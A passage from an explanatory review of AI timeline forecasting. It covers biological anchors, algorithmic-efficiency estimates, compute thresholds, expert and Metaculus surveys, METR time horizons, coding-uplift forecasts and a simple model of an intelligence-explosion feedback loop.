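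An emulation needs all three capabilities, so it can't arrive until the last of them is ready. If each has an even chance of being ready by 2050, and the chances are independent, the probability that all three will be ready by then is one in eight. A forecaster who knows a lot about computing and little about scanning can easily miss this and date emulation from the computing trend alone.

Scanning has fallen behind. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map alone is not a working model of a brain.

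The order in which these technologies arrive also affects how emulation develops. If computing power comes last, people will probably see emulated mice well before emulated humans, and the first human emulation will run slowly and at great expense. If modelling comes last, large computers will already exist, and someone could soon run many fast copies. Two forecasts with the same date for the first human emulation may therefore imply very different delays before emulation changes the world.

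### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the total computation developers would need to train a transformative AI system, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Earlier comparisons focused on how fast a computer must run to keep up with a brain. Sarma and colleagues call Cotra's model the most influential of its kind.

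The forecast has four steps.

1. **Training computation required.** Cotra took 10^15 operations per second as a central estimate for the brain. A person who learns for a billion seconds, about 32 years, uses 10^24 operations, which is the starting point for the lowest anchor. The highest adds up the work of all nervous systems over the course of evolution and comes to about 10^41. Most of the weight went to anchors in between, which assume a neural network of roughly brain-like size and estimate how much training it would need. Cotra kept 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough.
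2. **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit.
3. **Price of computing.** A dollar would buy twice as much computation about every two and a half years, and this too would level off.
4. **Willingness to spend.** The largest training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double every two years until it reached about 1% of US economic output.

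Steps 3 and 4 give the largest training run that anyone can afford in a given year, and steps 1 and 2 give the probability that a run of that size is enough. Cotra's median was about 2050.

The forecast date depends heavily on the first step, estimating how much computation is required. The anchors for that estimate span 17 orders of magnitude, and the model assumes only modest growth in available computation. After 2025, algorithms, prices and spending together increase it about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by two and a half years. Once spending levels off, the same error shifts it by about four years. Sarma and colleagues object that modest changes in the biological estimates can move the forecast by decades, and that the step from brain-equivalent computation to human-level ability is an undemonstrated assumption. They add that no one has systematically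 replicated the model or tried to break it.

Cotra revised the forecast in 2022, moving the median to around 2040. One reason was that the forecast now required less of the AI, since one that could automate AI research might be transformative soon afterwards, even if it could not do everything else. Cotra also put more weight on the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough for long ones. Progress in algorithms and growth in training runs had exceeded the original assumptions. According to Sarma and colleagues, a 2025 analysis that used newer trends in models of this type produced central dates around 2030.

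Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps this structure but doesn't base its computing requirement on biology. It combines the requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the availability and cost of computing. Epoch AI describes the output as the date when transformative AI "will be deployed", but these four parts estimate when a developer will have enough computing power to train such a system. They don't include the additional time needed to train it, sell it and get people to use it.

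### How fast the requirement falls

Inputs such as computation follow steadier trends than inventions. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, through several changes in how those models work. Thousands of engineers contribute to this trend, so no single success or failure affects it much, whereas an invention may depend on a single idea.

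Inventions complicate forecasts by changing how much computation developers need to train an AI system. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "algorithmic progress" and defines it as a reduction in the training computation required for a given level of ability. It notes that the name is slightly misleading because better data also contributes.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the training computation needed for a given level of ability. It places 179 models on a single scale of ability, using scores from 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's ability is *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computation used in training and *b* reflects the quality of the model's algorithms and data. To find *k*, it compares small and large models from the same family, which share a training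 recipe and differ mainly in computation. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The authors give a range of 1 to 50 around that sixfold figure because they estimated *k* from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two families imply gains of four- or fivefold a year and the third implies twentyfold, a difference they could not explain. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the estimate rose to about ninefold.

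The sixfold figure passes a rough check. Frontier ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms and data account for 0.297 of that. Training computation would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year, which is within the range Sarma and colleagues report, to explain the remaining 0.25 or so. On this estimate, software contributes slightly more than hardware. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve only about 1.3-fold a year.

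Suppose a system needs a thousand times more computation than today's largest training run. If hardware use grows fourfold a year and nothing else changes, training runs will reach that size in about 5.0 years. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, effective computation will grow 24-fold a year and reach the requirement in about 2.2 years. The system will then need only about 20 times as much hardware as today's largest run, because efficiency gains will have cut the computation required about 50-fold.

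Other estimates of efficiency gains vary widely. An earlier paper led by Ho, with data from 2012 to 2023, found gains of about threefold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found gains of 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It measured how quickly developers can match an ability that someone has already reached. A commenter objected that the result depends on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their makers had reached the frontier by using enormous amounts of computation with relatively poor algorithms, so the next models to match them looked very efficient. The lower estimates are probably the better guide for dating the first system with a given ability, because its developers have no earlier system to copy.

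The table extends the illustration to these estimates, again with hardware use growing fourfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Hardware alone | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | Ho's earlier paper | 2.8 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 1.3 years |

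The dates in the table vary by less than four years, but this narrow range depends on two assumptions: that the forecaster knows the gap is a thousandfold, and that hardware and algorithms improve independently.

The second assumption is doubtful, because researchers need computers to test new algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which investment in computing also drives algorithmic progress. They measured ability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and concluded that ability grows in proportion to the growth in computing. In the illustration, slowing the growth of hardware use from fourfold to twofold a year would halve its rate of growth. The gap would then close in 2.8 years if algorithms kept their own pace, or in 4.3 years if they slowed in proportion.

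Growth in AI computing capacity could plausibly slow. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity has grown a thousandfold since early 2022, or about fivefold a year. Some of that growth came from redirecting resources that already existed for other purposes, which can happen only once. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch factories to AI chips.

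Efficiency gains also depend on scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the switch in 2017 and 2018 from an older kind of neural network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improved efficiency, and the advantage grows with the amount of computation. If so, no single yearly figure applies to both small and large systems. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem but lacked the data to correct for it. Computing power is necessary but not sufficient, because a developer who put a modern amount of computation into the older design would get a much weaker system.

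### What the laboratories have disclosed

Outsiders usually have to guess how much computation went into a model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published some of the company's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set records. Public estimates of training computation had typically been too high.

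backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Even so, the disclosure would have surprised anyone who extrapolated from Anthropic's earlier statements. Willison (2025) recorded a correction from the company, which said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. More than a year later, most of its releases were still below 10^26, though they were far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

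If outsiders overestimated the computation behind earlier models in the same way, they have also been underestimating gains in efficiency, because those models used less computation than outsiders thought. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which supports the link that Whitfill and colleagues built into their model.

Some forecasters track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, in the hope that it will be a closer guide to ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models, which have transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Loss has fallen regularly as computation has increased, so forecasters can project it years ahead. But Pachocki stresses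 that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which values. A forecaster in 2023 might have correctly predicted when loss would reach 0.8 without knowing that a model at that level would be able to prove theorems.

Models with the same loss can also differ in ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their losses are almost identical, at 0.902 to 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The later models had much more reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

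The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's model loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital, but measured capability has not improved correspondingly faster.

### Computing thresholds as a proxy

Even so, regulators use computing thresholds. Barnett (2025) describes proposals that would require developers to report training runs above a certain size, submit to monitoring or, above some level, not train at all. Unlike a test of ability, such a threshold can be applied before training starts, because a developer already knows roughly how much computation a run will use. Large runs also need many specialized chips in one place, which makes them comparatively hard to hide.

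Sarma and colleagues object that computation is only loosely connected to ability and that developers may game the rule, for example by stopping just below the threshold. Kaplan similarly worries that limits on pretraining loss might push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning and create new safety risks.

Anthropic's disclosure shows that computation and ability can be only loosely connected. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs"), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the views of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss highly capable models, and said that relying on it had left the Hugging Face hack outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California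 law on frontier AI. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, although it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most competitors'.

The problem is harder for international agreements. backslashN notes that many proposals rely on monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous system. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters become sufficient, and there are many more of those to monitor. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a system that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about fifteen months, so Anthropic's tenfold reduction would offset little more than a year of progress.

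## Dating what AI can do

Forecasters who predict when AI will be "as capable as a human" must first decide which tasks count, which humans to compare it with, how often it may fail and how much it may cost. Each choice moves the date, and without these decisions nobody could later judge whether the forecast was right. A threshold such as 10^26 operations in a training run is easier to check, because doing so requires only the developer's records.

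The date when AI can do tasks of a given length can shift by more than a year depending on the success rate required. METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that METR's measure doubles every four to four and a half months. If it doubles every four months, the 80% time horizon would take about 14 months to grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes.

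A forecaster must also say whether the system has to exist. In one large survey, a task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Other forecasts require a public announcement or a product on sale, so a date that appears to be for capability also depends partly on deployment.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports the results of that survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted in October 2023. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. Several of the organizers worked at AI Impacts. The survey repeated many questions from earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022.

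The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each, while the other half received three years and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Their headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the year a typical respondent would name.

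The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. The 50% date had moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but it moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The form of the question mattered more. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those who were given years and asked for probabilities.

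Older surveys are hard to compare because they can define the same term differently. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about 170 researchers when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", and the median answer was 2040. They defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a much less demanding test than the 2016 survey's, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply. The later date in 2016 is therefore poor evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic.

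Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it. In one survey, AI researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture less than three years after the survey.

Most respondents did not treat high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the singularity. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

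### The 69-year gap

The survey also covered the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. On the average curve, the probability of FAOL reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2164 and the gap was 104 years.

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues interpret the gap as the time between inventing machines and putting them to work, describing FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". If they were right, the survey would directly estimate the delay between a capability and its use, and that delay would be most of a century.

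The wording of the questions contradicts this. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" and exclude cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The FAOL definition requires only that the machines "could be built", so if anything it requires less than the HLMI definition.

The respondents' combined answers also gave FAOL a far lower probability than HLMI, which is inconsistent. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up a nurse's job, a plumber's job or any other, including coordinating those tasks. HLMI therefore implies FAOL, so the probability of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as that of HLMI.

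Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. A respondent who feared a war or a collapse in research could reasonably have given a later date for FAOL. But this would explain the 69-year gap only if respondents expected disruptions to hold AI back for decades.

The order of the questions may have contributed more. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the phrase "every task". Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction and thought about adoption, but there is no way to tell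 from the survey how many did.

Much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates comes from the long tail of the FAOL answers. The dates for a 10% chance are only ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. The dates for a 50% chance are 69 years apart, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

Another part of the survey gives some support to the HLMI date. Respondents estimated how much of the progress towards human-level performance their area had made since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median estimate would put human-level performance 19 years away, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each estimate covered only one area of AI, and reaching human level in all of them would take longer.

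The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 mostly reflects how far a change in wording can move a forecast, which makes both dates less trustworthy. Researchers who want to estimate the delay before adoption need to ask forecasters about adoption.

### A panel with separate questions for AGI and its impact

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which treated capability and impact separately from the start. The panel surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

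The panel's definition of AGI is much more precise than most. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. HLMI, by contrast, includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, but they don't have to be on sale.

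The question was whether more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% probability. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including that chance, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the medians as if they were one person's answers, so it is only approximate.)

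To forecast AI's impact, the panel used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

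Those figures add up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. The same panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Even level 9 or above, at 35%, is more likely than AGI. Many of the experts must therefore expect AI to transform society before it meets the panel's test for AGI, or without ever meeting it.

The panel had answered the same question about impact nine months earlier. Among those who took part both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

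### Metaculus and its two kinds of general AI

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can predict when an AI system will pass a stated test, and the site combines the predictions. It has two main questions about AGI, each with nearly 2,000 forecasters. In mid-2026 the median date for the first "weakly general" system was September 3, 2027, and half of the probability fell between September 2026 and November 2029. For the first "general" system the median was November 8, 2030, and the corresponding range was March 2028 to October 2036.

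The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes part of the weaker test. A single system must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture, explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and explain how it does both. By 2026 the leading models were solving far harder mathematics than the SAT's, so the date now depends on the other criteria, and perhaps on whether anyone tests one system on all of them.

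The stronger test starts with a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio, in which human judges try to expose the machine, according to the copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site (*When will the first general AI system be devised*). The test also includes robotic skills. Neither test has a criterion for cost or jobs. A system could pass both and still be too expensive to replace anyone, which is one reason the Metaculus dates are so much earlier than the panel's.

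The medians also move a lot. In late October 2025, the Metaculus median for the general system was June 2033, more than two years later than the median in mid-2026. Earlier in 2026, the median for the weakly general system was June 2028. When The Decoder wrote about that question, the median was January 2026, but no system had passed by the end of that month.

The site's names can also be misleading, because its forecasts suggest that superintelligence will arrive before the first "general" AI. In a third question, forecasters estimate how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and their median is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the date for the first "general" system. Medians do not strictly add up in this way, and only 357 people answered the third question.

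| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | What else has to be true | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Nothing; feasibility is enough | 2047 |
| FAOL, 2023 survey | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | Nothing; feasibility is enough | 2116 |
| AGI, expert panel | Outperform 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labor; most panelists agree | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
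| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | Pass a short list of tests, including an exam and a video game | Publicly announced | September 2027 |
| General AI, Metaculus | Pass a two-hour adversarial conversation and other tests, including robotics | Publicly announced | November 2030 |

### Time horizons as a forecasting input

A narrower ability might be easier to date. The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder. An AI qualifies if the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition doesn't need a list of tasks, but no company is likely to test it by giving up its engineers or its AI, so forecasters have to rely on something they can measure.

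At first the group used METR's time horizons. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR built the original measure. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps, which take a person a few seconds, to research problems, which take experts eight hours. It ranked every task by how long people take to do it. This put weak and strong models on the same scale and let METR draw one trend line through six years of progress. Second Thoughts argued that the trend was little help in predicting when AI would replace most workers.

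To date Automated Coder from this trend, a forecaster must decide how long a time horizon it would need. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer.

The shape of the trend matters even more. The 80% horizon stood at about 1.5 hours that April, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, so the required horizon was log₂(2,000/1.5), or about 10.4, doublings away. At four months each, those doublings would take until autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, more than a year sooner, which requires the doublings to speed up. The group admits that people disagree strongly about how much they will.

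The expert panel's answers imply the opposite. The experts expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but did not expect eight hours until 2030. The horizon would therefore double more than once in eight months, then little more than once in the next three or four years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. While the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

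The choice of tasks also affects the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On randomly selected work inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. If the ratio for company work stays constant, the horizon on that work lags METR's trend by only four to six months.

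In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that the difference between benchmarks and real work grows every month, based on data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. He finds that the time horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. He attributes the difference to how benchmark tasks are selected, since a computer must be able to score them, while real work is often messier. Redwood Research, however, saw no rapid growth in the difference. If Naam is right, forecasters can't correct for the difference just by adding a fixed delay, because the delay keeps growing.

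### Dating Automated Coder from coding uplift

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead introduced their preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the excess, uplift − 1, and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals.

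Let *u* be the uplift today, *U* the uplift that corresponds to Automated Coder, and *T* the doubling time of the excess. The wait is then

*T* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months, which puts Automated Coder in May 2028.

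The table changes one of these estimates at a time and counts from mid-August 2026.

| Change | Doublings needed | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 2.66 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 8.89 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Target of 32 | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |

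The choice of target affects the forecast least, which is the method's main advantage over time horizons. Choosing a target of 32 instead of 20 changes the forecast date by less than four months. The estimate of today's uplift matters much more, and the evidence for it is poor.

All the alternative figures in the table come from the group's own discussion. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for today's uplift. METR found a range of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of developers, but thinks it is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. At the other end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between 1.04 and 4 that also takes account of a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.

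The doubling time is based on even less evidence. Anthropic's staff surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues raised this to 3.5 months because the model behind the second figure was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo went up to five months in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. They expect that staff overestimate the benefit, but argue that a constant bias would not greatly affect the growth rate. However, the two surveys differed, as the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Small errors in the first figure also have large effects on the estimate. If uplift had started at 1.5, the excess would have grown only sixfold, and the raw doubling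 time would be 2.7 months.

A reader commenting on the post made a more basic objection, that however much AI multiplies the output of human engineers, the result is zero if a company has none. Uplift can reach 20 while people still do 5% of the work, and a company in that position would still need its engineers. In its full model, the group deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and calculates that this happens at an uplift of 32 in the median case. The simple version uses 20 because companies can also use AI for tasks that it does less efficiently than people.

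Lifland and colleagues added a third method, based on revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. They extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

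All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the parameters for every method and fed them into the same model of AI progress. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed what they already believed.

Their final forecasts include considerations outside the model, and they differ widely:

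| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo also considered how reality compared with *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario, in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At that pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland put his date later mainly because models tend to have undiscovered flaws and because a shortage of good training data could slow progress. Halstead thought unreliable or poorly aligned AI might stop uplift from growing as fast as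 technical skill.

These dates had already moved both later and earlier. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo as expecting, in December 2025, that the milestone would come "around 2030", later than he had expected when the scenario came out. Over the next eight months, his median moved about two years earlier.

### The revision of November 2026

The August forecast lasted less than three months. On November 5, METR published a report on its 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

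Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches 1 + 0.8 × 0.9. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%. The group began looking for mistakes in the model, although one surprise of that size does not prove it wrong.

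They also changed the milestone to Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is more demanding than Automated Coder because it includes deciding which research is worth doing. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Their methods still gave dates more than a year apart. The August model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027, while an extrapolation from staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

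Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026) lists METR's own reservations. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

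METR treated the staff's own productivity estimates as very weak evidence. In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were their true coding uplift, the simple August formula would put Automated Coder less than four months away, in early 2027. In April, Kokotajlo had already halved the staff's earlier figure of 4, and nobody has measured how much the October figure should be reduced.

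In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were reacting to news they should have taken into account months earlier. The group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Its members had not agreed on whether to assume this until August, so their earlier dates may have allowed for government intervention to different degrees.

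## From capability to runaway improvement

An AI that can replace a company's programmers, or even its best researchers, is only a capability milestone. An intelligence explosion also requires Good's loop of machines designing better machines to continue without the gains shrinking at each step. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems that get better and faster at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds systems that enlarge it further.

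Such loops are common and rarely run away (better chips, for example, run better software for designing the next chips), so forecasters have to estimate how strong this one is.

### A simple model of the loop

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let *L* be the amount of research labor. Economists who study innovation often assume that

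growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by about a quarter unless the workforce grows.

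If only humans do the research, progress slows unless people keep joining the field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If doubling the quality of the software lets the same chips run twice as many equally able AI researchers, *L* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, continues at a constant rate if they are equal, and slows otherwise. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

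| λ − β | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to improve about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 21 months | 121 months |

In the first row, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 46 months (6 / (1 − 0.87)). This is a finite-time singularity, a date at which the equation gives an infinite value. No real system can reach one, so something the model omits must slow the growth before month 46. The date is still informative because, in the model, software improves a thousandfold by month 35 and a millionfold before month 44.

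The last row shows that a feedback loop too weak to cause runaway improvement can still matter a great deal. Software improves a thousandfold in ten years without human researchers or new chips. People living through that decade might well call it transformative, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

### How gradual automation can cross a sharp threshold

Full automation is an extreme case. If AI instead does a share *f* of the research and a fixed number of people, *H*, do the rest, research labor can be modeled as *H*^(1−*f*) × *A*^*f*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*f*λ−β), so progress accelerates only if *f* is greater than β/λ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, AI would have to do more than two thirds of the research.

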